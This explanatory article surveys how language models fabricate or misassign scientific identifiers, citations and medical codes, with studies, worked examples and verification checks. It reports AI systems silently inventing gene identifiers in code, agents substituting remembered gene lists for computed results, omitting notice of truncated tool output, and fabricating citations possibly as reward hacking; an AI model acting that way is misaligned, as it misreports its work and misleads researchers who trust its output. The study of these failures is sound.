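# Fabricated identifiers and references in scientific databases and research pipelines

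## What identifiers do in research and how a language model invents one

A fabricated identifier is a string that has the correct form for a scientific database or a literature reference but does not refer to anything. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce such strings as a by-product of how they generate text. Scientists use these models to write analysis code, annotate genes, fill in database entries and draft papers. Fabricated identifiers from any of these tasks can enter the published record, where readers and other programs treat them as real.

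Research relies on identifiers because names are ambiguous. The literature may use half a dozen names for one gene and the same abbreviation for several. A registry removes the ambiguity by issuing a string that stands for exactly one thing and keeping a record of that thing. Looking up the string to retrieve its record is called resolving it. Software depends on identifiers more than human readers do. For example, a program that joins a table of gene activity to a table of gene functions matches rows by comparing identifiers character by character, without checking whether the match makes biological sense.

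| Kind of identifier | Example | What it resolves to |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembl gene identifier | ENSG00000012048 | The human gene BRCA1, some variants of which raise the risk of breast cancer |
| Gene Ontology term | GO:0005634 | The term "nucleus", a part of the cell |
| Sequence accession number | NC_045512.2 | The reference genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19 |
| PubMed ID | 13054692 | Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA |
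| DOI | 10.1038/nclimate3004 | "Greening of the Earth and its drivers", by Zhu and colleagues, in *Nature Climate Change* (2016) |

The course text *8.6 Gene Identifiers* gives ENSG00000012048 as the identifier for the human gene BRCA1 in Ensembl, a database of annotated genomes. According to Ensembl's *Stable IDs*, each identifier starts with ENS, followed by a species prefix (none for humans, MUS for mice), a prefix for the type of feature (G for a gene), and a unique eleven-digit number. Anyone who knows the scheme can read the species and feature type from the letters, but nothing in the digits indicates that BRCA1 is linked to breast cancer.

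The other four work similarly. The Gene Ontology is a controlled list of defined terms for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. An accession number is the label a database assigns to a deposited record. PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. A DOI (digital object identifier) links to a publication's current location, even if the publisher has moved it.

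### How a model writes one

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A long number is usually split into several tokens. Given the text "The Gene Ontology identifier for nucleus is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "GO:" a digit is nearly certain, and after seven digits the number is nearly certain to end, because every Gene Ontology code in the training text consists of "GO:" followed by seven digits.

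Only training text that pairs "nucleus" with 0005634 can make the model likely to produce those seven digits. If the pairing was common, the probability concentrates on the right number, but if it was rare or absent, the probability spreads over many numbers that look equally plausible, and the model still outputs one of them. The model doesn't check the registry at any step, and a reader can't tell by looking at a code whether it was guessed or learned from training text.

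Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, tested memorization and generalization separately. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 200 pairs of terms and Gene Ontology codes. When asked for the codes of those same terms, the model newly got 77% right. On about 1,600 terms outside the training set, it newly got 0.7% right and lost 1.8% that it had previously got right, so the training taught it about 150 separate facts and no general rule. Gene symbols, by contrast, can be partly inferred, because a symbol such as TP53 resembles the name it stands for, "tumor protein p53". After the same kind of training on gene symbols, the model newly matched 7.0% of unseen proteins to their symbols and lost 4.6%, a small net gain.

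The same contrast appeared in GPT-4o, a much larger model released in 2024, without any extra training. It gave the right symbol for 95.3% of proteins but the right code for only 35.6% of Gene Ontology terms. Newer models have presumably memorised more codes, but even a larger model can't deduce an arbitrary number from the meaning of the term it identifies. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) found that exposure to an identifier was the strongest predictor of a correct link.

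### Facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a mathematical answer to how often a model should get such facts wrong. It covers hallucinations, the field's word for plausible falsehoods in a model's output. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI and the fourth was at Georgia Tech. The paper explains first how these errors arise and then why they survive later training.

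The first part concerns the base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues turn such a model into a classifier that counts a string as valid if the model gives it more probability than a uniform guess among the wrong strings would. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate of at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus small corrections. On arbitrary codes that never appeared in training, the classifier can do little better than a coin toss, so its error rate is near one half and the rate of generated errors is close to one.

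The proof uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such codes there are. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements that pair a term with its code: five about the nucleus, three about the cytosol and one each about two rarer terms. Two of the ten statements concern a term that appears only once, so Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern a term the corpus never mentioned. The model may well have memorised the two terms that appear once; they are counted only to estimate how much the corpus is missing.

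For a realistic corpus the bound reads, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between the probability the model assigns to its favoured strings and their true probability. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements about seven-digit codes, 20 million of which concern a term that appears in no other statement. Then s is 0.20, the second term is negligible because nearly ten million wrong codes are available, and the third is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong code for at least 18.5% of questions. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the formula would give no positive lower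 bound, so the result is useful only for large corpora.

The 2025 proof extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or answers of "I don't know". *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns that agree with the 2023 prediction. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how regular the facts are. The 2025 proof makes a strong assumption of this kind, that each correct answer is chosen uniformly at random from the candidates. Real identifiers fit this assumption only approximately, because many registries issue numbers in sequence.

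Literature references fit the theory less well than gene codes do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument for *Nature*, notes that a publication usually appears many times, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore be facts that appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for fabricating them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does, which is plausible, but they do not test this. Home pages and talk announcements also often give a paper's title without its DOI, which may contribute to the problem.

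### Tests that reward guessing

A finished chatbot need not invent codes. Kalai and colleagues stress that the floor applies to calibrated base models, and that a program which answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that later training has not produced this behaviour because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Guessing therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining, even for a model with only a 5% chance of guessing a code, which would average 0.05 points instead of zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

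They also had GPT-5 answer each question in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but a score that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore discard the safer version. This shows that the incentive to guess exists, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that evaluations do not themselves directly cause hallucinations.

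Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and has no internal way to detect when it lacks the facts, so changing how models are scored cannot fix the problem. As evidence, they report tests in which a "Licensing Oracle", an external checker that blocks any answer it cannot validate, stopped every false answer.

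The experiment supports external checking but is weak evidence that incentives cannot work. A model can produce the words "I don't know" like any others, and GPT-5-mini abstains often enough to make far fewer errors on SimpleQA than its predecessor, o4-mini. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this but regard learned abstention as another text pattern with no knowledge behind it. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite earlier findings that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answer is accurate.

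In November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reported a more direct test, which put 900 questions to twelve openly available models. Some were base models, and others had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models and lowered it in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

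Naboulsi expected that if rewards for answers that look well sourced caused the rise, it would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. The result could also occur because a model trained to follow instructions supplies a citation when the user requests one. The models were smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems. Still, the finding casts doubt on the idea that telling a chatbot to cite its sources makes it more reliable.

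### Four kinds of wrong string

An invented identifier has the right format. If the registry has left most of its possible numbers unused, it has probably never issued that one, and a lookup will expose the invention. The Gene Ontology has about 43,000 terms and room for ten million, so a random code would match a real term about once in 230 tries. But PubMed has issued its numbers almost consecutively into the tens of millions, so a made-up PubMed ID in that range will nearly always return a real paper on an unrelated subject.

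The string is then a misassigned identifier, a real one attached to the wrong thing. An author who labels the nucleus GO:0005829 makes the same mistake, since that code belongs to the cytosol. The lookup succeeds, so readers can find the error only if they compare the returned record with what the author meant.

Some identifiers that seem fabricated were once correct. Ensembl retires or merges identifiers when its model of a gene changes dramatically, and a search of the current release then fails just as it would for an invented string. Searching the archive described in Ensembl's *ID History* distinguishes the two, so a check that skips this step will wrongly flag outdated identifiers as fabricated.

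The last kind, the chimeric reference, combines parts of real publications. Smith, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a referenced estimate of the Earth's vegetation biomass. The model cited "Greening of the Earth and its drivers" by Zhu and colleagues, the real paper in the table above, but gave the journal as *Nature* and the year as 2020. The DOI it supplied began 10.1038/s41586-020, the pattern for a *Nature* article of that year. These digits match the wrong journal and year that came just before them, as one would expect of text written token by token.

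A search for the title is falsely reassuring because it finds a real paper. Detecting the chimera requires comparing every field. Zhu and colleagues' paper also contains no biomass estimate. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, list real papers cited for claims they don't support as a separate hazard, and someone has to read the paper to catch this.

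A failure is loud if it stops the program or returns an error, so that somebody has to deal with it, and silent if the program keeps running and returns a plausible result from a wrong string.

Silent errors in identifiers and references to nonexistent papers both predate language models. Microsoft Excel by default converts text that resembles a date into a date, so the gene symbol SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, screened 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files and found such errors in 704, about a fifth. In 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that it had renamed the genes to avoid these errors, so SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2. In 2021 Abeysooriya and colleagues, in *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned*, reported the same fault in 31% of 11,117 papers.

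## Invented gene and species names in data analysis

In *Claude invented my gene IDs*, bioinformatics director Ming "Tommy" Tang describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to highlight certain genes on a volcano plot. Each dot on such a plot represents a gene, placed horizontally by how much its activity differs between two groups of samples and vertically by the strength of the statistical evidence for that difference. Tang named the genes by their symbols, but the data listed them by Ensembl identifier, so Claude Code had to translate between the two. It made up identifiers in the right format and gave no error or warning that it couldn't translate the symbols.

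Tang caught the problem by checking the mapping table, which pairs each gene symbol with an identifier, and by looking at a positive control, a gene that should have been more active in one group. The control's dot was in the wrong place, probably because the gene had been given another gene's identifier. An identifier that Ensembl never issued would have matched no row of the data, leaving no dot to highlight.

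This is one practitioner's report, so it can't show how often this happens, and the newsletter does not give the model version, the prompt or the number of wrong identifiers. Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, tested the same translation on the free versions of six chatbots in January 2025. Given 100 human gene symbols, the chatbots returned the right Ensembl identifier 5% of the time on average. Most of the wrong answers were identifiers of other genes, some did not exist, and at least one, for a mouse gene, was one that Ensembl had retired.

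All six chatbots also wrote R code for a volcano plot that worked at the first attempt. When working code contains wrong identifiers, it is likely to produce wrong results without raising an error. The models in Forero's test, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are long out of date, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to current models. But the gap between writing code and recalling identifiers follows from how models store arbitrary numbers, so a smaller gap may well persist.

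### Ten genes and a table join

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of ten genes a drug affects. A results file lists the change in activity for every human gene by Ensembl identifier. The researcher gives a model the ten gene symbols, and the model writes a table pairing each symbol with an identifier, then joins it to the results. Seven identifiers are correct. The other three are errors that Forero recorded from real chatbots, but the drug and its effects are made up.

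| Gene requested | Identifier in the model's table | Gene it belongs to | Effect of the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANKS6 | ENSG00000108779 | None | The gene disappears |
| MAP1LC3C | ENSG00000162339 | None | The gene disappears |
| ACAT1 | ENSG00000138668 | HNRNPD | HNRNPD's result appears under the name ACAT1 |

The drug actually doubles the activity of six of the ten genes, and all six are among the seven with correct identifiers. It has no effect on ANKS6, MAP1LC3C or ACAT1. It also doubles the activity of HNRNPD, which was not one of the genes in question.

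The join returns eight rows, and seven of them show a doubling. The summary then reads "the drug doubled the activity of 88% of the genes", when the correct figure is 60%. The percentage doesn't show that the total has shrunk from ten to eight. ACAT1 also appears among the genes that responded, so somebody might plan an experiment on it.

The software is working as designed. The `merge` functions in R and pandas, the main Python library for tables, both keep only matching rows by default. Keeping all ten rows would leave blanks for the two missing genes. R's averaging function returns a blank if any value is blank, which draws attention to the problem, but the pandas version skips the blanks and returns a number.

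A check that the joined table still has ten rows would stop this program. It would not notice ACAT1, though, and if all three identifiers had belonged to other genes it would have passed. Since most of the errors in Forero's test were of that sort, a better check looks up each identifier and compares the symbol that comes back with the symbol requested:

`assert (genes["id"].map(official_symbol) == genes["symbol"]).all()`

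Here `genes` is the model's table and `official_symbol` is a lookup built from Ensembl's list of genes. The two nonexistent identifiers return a blank, the third returns HNRNPD where the table has ACAT1, and the program stops before the join. The line will sometimes stop on a correct identifier because a gene has been renamed, as SEPT2 was to SEPTIN2, but these false alarms take a minute to clear up. Tang recommends the same comparison, using the R packages biomaRt or AnnotationDbi or the genome's annotation file. Database curators have a similar check that pairs each identifier with its label. Building the mapping table from the annotation file is simpler still, because the model then never writes an identifier.

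Code should make the comparison, because language models are unreliable at it. In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) gave openly available models a drug name and a SMILES string (a text encoding of a molecule's structure) and asked whether the two referred to the same molecule. When the name belonged to a different but structurally similar molecule, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the false pairs. When they had to choose between the right name and a wrong one, they scored 56.4% to 73.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The leading commercial models are larger and may do better, but a string comparison takes almost no computation and doesn't make this kind of error.

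### Gene lists that come back changed

Models also drop and add genes in tasks that don't involve a join. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* (Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on a step in diagnosing rare genetic diseases. Sequencing a patient's genome often finds suspicious variants in dozens of genes, and a doctor needs to know which to examine first. Each model received a patient's symptoms and a list of 5 to 100 genes, one of which was the known cause, and was asked to rank the genes. A valid answer contains exactly the same genes in a new order.

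Many answers did not. These are the results for 250 lists per model and prompt, with symptoms described in ordinary language:

| Model | Prompt | Answers missing a supplied gene | Answers with a gene not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain | 42.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | Detailed | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Detailed | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| Falcon 180B | Plain | 44.0% | 6.8% |
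| Falcon 180B | Detailed | 12.0% | 30.8% |

The detailed prompt told the models not to include any gene the user had not provided, but all three models added genes more often with it than with the plain prompt. It also differed from the plain prompt in other ways, including a sample answer with the placeholder names Gene1, Gene2 and Gene3, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. The detailed prompt did not reliably reduce omissions either. On 2,500 lists from a database of Saudi patients, GPT-4 left out genes in 14.5% of answers with the plain prompt and 24.7% with the detailed one.

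The added genes in this count are any that were not on the list, so many of them may be real genes. Omissions are probably more serious for a patient, because the missing gene may be the cause of the disease. One line of code that compares the input and output gene sets detects both additions and omissions.

It doesn't catch inventions in the reasons a model gives. GPT-4 justified one of its choices with a "TOR3A syndrome", which Kafkas and colleagues could not find in the literature. The model seems to have carried the disease over from TOR1A, a similarly named gene that is linked to a movement disorder. It also seems to have confused MYH4, which has no known link to deafness, with MYH14, which does.

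The rankings were still useful. In five patients whose diagnosis was already known, GPT-4 put the right gene among its top five for all five, and Exomiser, a specialist program, did so for two. Five patients is a very small sample, and all three models are now old, but the result does explain why a laboratory might want to use a model even though it can't reliably copy a list.

### Species that do not exist

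Unlike an arbitrary number, a bacterium's name has a recognizable form. It consists of a genus and a species epithet, usually in Latin form, so a reader can tell that "Blue Apple" is not one. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make the same distinction. Their larger aim was to use models to fill gaps in databases of bacterial traits, such as whether a species can move or form spores, and a model that accepts any plausible name would be hazardous for that purpose.

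They made up 200 names, 50 of each of four types:

- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field"
- invented Latin names, such as "Solispira lumina"
- a real genus with an invented epithet, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
- an invented genus with a real epithet, such as "Temporibacter coli"

The last two types are more realistic because half of each name appears in genuine papers. For every name, 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 had to rate their knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if the species was not real or recognised, or if there was no information about it. Any answer other than "NA" counted as a hallucination.

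Of 11,399 answers, 66% were "NA" and 33.6% claimed some knowledge of a species that does not exist. The remaining 38 were technical failures. The rate of false claims ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. It was 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4. Because the rates vary so much, the average mostly reflects how many small and old models were in the test, and it would be a mistake to quote 33.6% as the error rate of "AI".

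The models only had to pick a level of knowledge, so the figure also does not mean that they listed traits for a third of the fake species. A companion page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, classes "limited" as a partial hallucination. When only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge are counted, the rate was about 65% for the weakest models and 0% to 0.5% for the best. Still, a model that answers "limited" has treated the species as real, and it would quite likely give an answer if a pipeline then prompted it about whether the species forms spores.

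Münch and colleagues compared three versions of the prompt. Llama 3 8B, another small model, accepted 98% of the fake names when the prompt did not mention "NA" and 97.5% when a short prompt offered it as an answer. The rate fell to 74% only when a longer prompt also defined each level, for example by describing "limited" as fewer than ten scientific articles. Larger models such as GPT-4 accepted at most 1.5% with all three versions. A sentence that allows a model to answer "NA" may therefore do very little to reduce errors in the models that accept the most fake names.

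A model can also have a low error rate on fake names because it is cautious in general. When the researchers asked about real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as other models did. Training models to abstain could likewise make them withhold answers about real species. A model also cannot distinguish an invented name from that of a species described after its training data ended, but looking the name up in the List of Prokaryotic Names with Standing in Nomenclature, a register of published names, can immediately tell the two apart.

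For real species, the self-ratings give some indication of accuracy. Across models, accuracy on traits averaged 72.6% where the model rated its knowledge as limited and 79.7% where it rated it as extensive. Münch and colleagues kept only the "extensive" cases, which produced 1,382 trait assignments for 253 sparsely documented species. They then checked a sample of new assignments against the literature with the help of an AI agent. Of the 26 "extensive" entries with a clear result, 21 had direct support. That is accurate enough for a list that an expert will review, but a database that imported the entries unchecked would take in roughly one error for every four correct entries.

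### With and without a database

One remedy for a model that can't remember identifiers is to let it look them up. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*. GeneTuring has 1,600 questions in 16 tasks, one of which is to convert 100 Ensembl identifiers to gene symbols, the reverse of what Tang needed. GPT-4o got 99% of these wrong from memory, but with web access it got 99% right. Models working from memory seldom answered that they couldn't do this task, although they often did when asked to match a raw DNA sequence to a genome.

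On two tasks about single-letter variants in DNA, though, GPT-4o did about as badly with web access as without it, probably because few web pages mention rare variants. A version of GPT-4o connected directly to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) answered every question in both tasks correctly.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) reports scores of 0.98 to 1.00 on the identifier task for openly available models with NCBI lookups, including fairly small ones. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) checked GeneTuring's reference answers against NCBI and Ensembl and corrected several. For example, it accepted PTRH1 as an official symbol for the gene alias "PTH1", an answer that would previously have been marked wrong.

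How often more recent models invent identifiers when working from memory depends on the kind of identifier. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write structured case records without tools, then checked the identifiers with code.

| Type of record | Records with an identifier error |
|---|---|
| Drugs | 13 of 30 |
| Cryo-electron microscopy | 3 of 10 |
| Proteins | 0 of 10 |
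| CRISPR gene editing | 0 of 10 |
| Large-scale molecular data (omics) | 0 of 10 |

The error-free results for genes and proteins are encouraging next to the 5% that Forero found, but ten records is a very small sample. Even if a quarter of all such records contained an error, a sample of ten would contain no errors about one time in eighteen. Case records are probably also skewed towards well-known genes, whose identifiers appear often in training text.

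Only one of the 13 drug errors was an identifier that does not exist in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules. Two were invalid DOIs, and the other ten were mismatches, such as the identifier or structure of a closely related form of the drug. Ma and colleagues report that their code repaired all 13 by searching ChEMBL for the drug's name, but such a search could not fix the two DOIs. The mismatches matter more, since a lookup alone would miss most of them.

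Agents, which are models that run programs and work through many steps on their own, may not use the data they are given. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested twelve recent models on 97 long analyses of real biological datasets, without network access. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.57 out of 1 without feedback. A language model then classified the failures in a sample of the subtasks. Made-up, placeholder or remembered output in place of a computed result accounted for 20% of the failure labels for Grok 4.3 and no more than 7% for any other model.

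Some agents wrote a list of genes from memory without opening the data, so they gave the textbook answer instead of the one for that dataset. Others computed a proper list and then added famous marker genes that the data did not support. The genes in such answers can all be real, so an identifier check would find nothing wrong. These percentages are shares of failures, not of all answers, and nobody compared the classifier's labels with human judgement. The instructions also told agents to work autonomously and not ask for clarification, which left them little room to say they couldn't do the task. The test suggests that most recent agents fail far more often by choosing the wrong genes from real results than by fabricating them.

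Access to outside sources helps a model only if they contain the record it needs. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 passages from the scientific literature and tested them on questions that require a database lookup. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 points for GPT-5.4, because papers rarely contain the information in database entries. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) also describe database questions as still difficult for current models.

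Even a direct connection to the right database can fail silently. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 biological resources that agents can reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading information. They wrote their tests to probe suspected faults, so the count doesn't measure how common such failures are.

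Most of the faults arose before the results reached the agent. The problem was in the database's programming interface in 52 cases and in the software connecting that interface to the agent in 25. One search tool, for example, could not distinguish a protein from its chemically modified form, so an agent asking about one could receive results for the other under a real identifier. The agent generally told the user when a service was unavailable, but it often failed to mention that a list of results might have been cut short.

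## Invented medical and ontology codes

Hospitals and researchers label diseases, symptoms and tests with codes from controlled vocabularies, so software can find every patient with high blood pressure whether the doctor wrote "hypertension" or "HTN". SNOMED CT, one of the largest vocabularies, gives every clinical concept a number ending in a check digit, which is computed from all the other digits. A program can therefore reject most made-up numbers without looking them up.

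Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested how often GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent SNOMED CT codes. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The dataset contains 272 hospital discharge summaries with about 79,000 labelled phrases. A specialised program was trained on 204 of the summaries, and the scores come from the other 68.

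Each model worked in four set-ups:

- Given spans: the model received the position of every phrase that needed a code and had to supply one for each.
- End-to-end: the model found the phrases itself, gave their exact character positions and assigned the codes.
- Mention-based: the model found the phrases and quoted them, stating for example that it meant the third "hypertension" in the note. A program then worked out the positions.
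- Retrieval: the model quoted the phrases without coding them. A program fetched the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose among them.

Born and colleagues then counted the codes that did not exist in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT. In each cell below, the first figure is their share of all codes the model wrote, and the second is their share of distinct codes.

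| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given spans | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| End-to-end | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Mention-based | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The two rates differ because models repeat real codes much more than invented ones. Suppose a model writes 100 codes, using 16 real codes 84 times in total and 16 invented codes once each. Then 16% of all the codes it writes are invented, but 50% of its distinct codes are invented. Born and colleagues' conclusion that 20% to 55% of the codes do not exist refers to distinct codes. If a hospital coded its records this way without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the entries would be invented.

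### Why the exact phrases did not help

All three models invented more codes when they were told which phrases to code than they did in the mention-based set-up, although this information should have made the task easier. Born and colleagues call the result paradoxical. The comparison with the end-to-end set-up is less clear. GPT-5.2 did worse when it was given the phrases, but for the two Claude models the invented share was about the same among all codes and smaller among distinct codes.

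The prompts may explain these results. When the spans were given, the models had to return exactly one code per phrase. In the mention-based set-up, they could leave out difficult phrases, and they did leave out many. The end-to-end prompt also told them to write a row of zeros if they were unsure or could not find a code. The given-spans figure probably comes closest to showing how well the models remember the codes, since they could not skip the hard cases.

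Many of the phrases for which the models most often invented codes did have a correct code. Born and colleagues examined the 100 phrases with the most invented codes in each set-up. Where the models chose the phrases themselves, between 50% and 81% of these had a code in the reference answers.

Most of the phrases for which the models most often invented codes were short laboratory abbreviations. MCV, MCH, MCHC and RDW, four standard red blood cell measurements, appear repeatedly in the lists for all three models, as does AnGap (the anion gap) in the lists for both Claude models. These tests are routine, and their names are very common in hospital notes. Across all phrases, Born and colleagues found no significant link between how often a phrase occurs and how often the models invent a code for it.

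### Outdated codes and codes from elsewhere

Without retrieval, 3.6% to 4.7% of the models' distinct codes were real but belonged to concepts that SNOMED CT now lists as inactive. The training text seldom includes the version a code came from, so a model can't easily learn that a code has been retired. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial coding service that Born and colleagues ran for comparison, had a similar rate of 3.5%.

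These codes are in addition to the invented ones in the table. With retrieval, GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes, but 0.6% of its distinct codes were inactive. The search index presumably still contained some retired concepts, which are easy to overlook when building an index.

Countries and companies can add their own codes to SNOMED CT through extensions. GPT-5.2 drew on five to eight extensions depending on the set-up, and Sonnet 4.5 on five to ten. When given the spans, Opus 4.6 used only two, one from Britain's National Health Service and one from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Such codes are valid, but a hospital's software may not recognise them, or two hospitals may end up with different codes for the same condition. Born and colleagues count extensions, not codes, so the scale of the problem is unclear. They also found about a dozen extension numbers that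 nobody has registered.

GPT-5.2 sometimes did not follow the instruction to use SNOMED CT and answered with codes from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. For MCV it gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that test, but also 33728-7, the LOINC code for the maximum dimension of a tumour. The table counts both as nonexistent, so some of GPT-5.2's apparent inventions are real codes from the wrong vocabulary.

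Models can use codes from the wrong coding system far more often than they invent them. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* tested models, including GPT-4o, on lists of codes for drug-safety studies. Of 364 errors, 268 were codes that the experts had included and the models had missed, 62 were codes from a different coding system, and only five were malformed or nonexistent. Most of the 62 were real SNOMED CT or drug codes, which the researchers marked as wrong because their reference lists used another numbering scheme for the same concepts.

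### Computing a check digit

A SNOMED CT code has a fixed structure, though its digits don't indicate what its concept means. According to SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation*, the last digit is a check digit, and the two digits before it, the partition identifier, show whether the code stands for a concept, a description or a relationship. Codes from an extension also contain a seven-digit number for the organisation that issued them. In 100005, the shortest example, 100 is the item number, 00 marks a concept in the international edition, and 5 is the check digit.

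SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* describes the method, which the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff devised. The method works through the digits from right to left, with position 0 reserved for the check digit. For 10000, the calculation starts with a running value of 0 and takes two steps at each position.

First, replace the digit using this row:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
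|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

A digit goes through the row once at position 1, twice at position 2, and so on. A 0 at position 3 becomes 1, then 5, then 8.

The next step combines the running value *a* with the replacement *b*, using a rule based on the symmetries of a pentagon. The digits 0 to 4 stand for rotations and 5 to 9 for reflections. "Mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5, which is always between 0 and 4, so −2 mod 5 is 3.

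| Running value *a* | Replacement *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0–4 | (a + b) mod 5 |
| 0–4 | 5–9 | 5 + (a + b) mod 5 |
| 5–9 | 0–4 | 5 + (a − b) mod 5 |
| 5–9 | 5–9 | (a − b) mod 5 |

For 10000 the calculation runs as follows:

| Position | Digit | Replacement | Old running value | New running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0 + 1) mod 5 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 + (1 + 5) mod 5 = 6 |
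| 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 | (6 − 8) mod 5 = 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 5 + (3 + 9) mod 5 = 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 + (7 − 2) mod 5 = 5 |

The check digit is the number that combines with the final value to give 0. Combining 5 with 5 gives (5 − 5) mod 5 = 0, so the check digit is 5 and the full code is 100005. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* lists this as the lowest code a concept can have.

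The order matters in this kind of arithmetic. Combining 1 with 5 gives 6, but combining 5 with 1 gives 9. The method therefore detects every swap of two neighbouring digits as well as every change to a single digit. SNOMED International's *Check-digit* explains that the digit is meant to catch mistakes in typing and copying. It can also catch codes invented by a language model, because a model that writes plausible digits one after another does not carry out this calculation. If the model's last digit is effectively random, it will be right about one time in ten.

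### How many inventions the digit would catch

Born and colleagues report nonexistent codes and malformed codes separately, and comparing the two shows how many invented codes the check digit could catch. With the spans given, 34.5% of Opus 4.6's distinct codes did not exist, and 34.1% were malformed, meaning they broke SNOMED CT's rules and could never have been issued. Nearly 99% of its invented codes were therefore detectable from the string alone. Across all nine combinations of model and set-up without retrieval, the share ranges from 96% to 99%.

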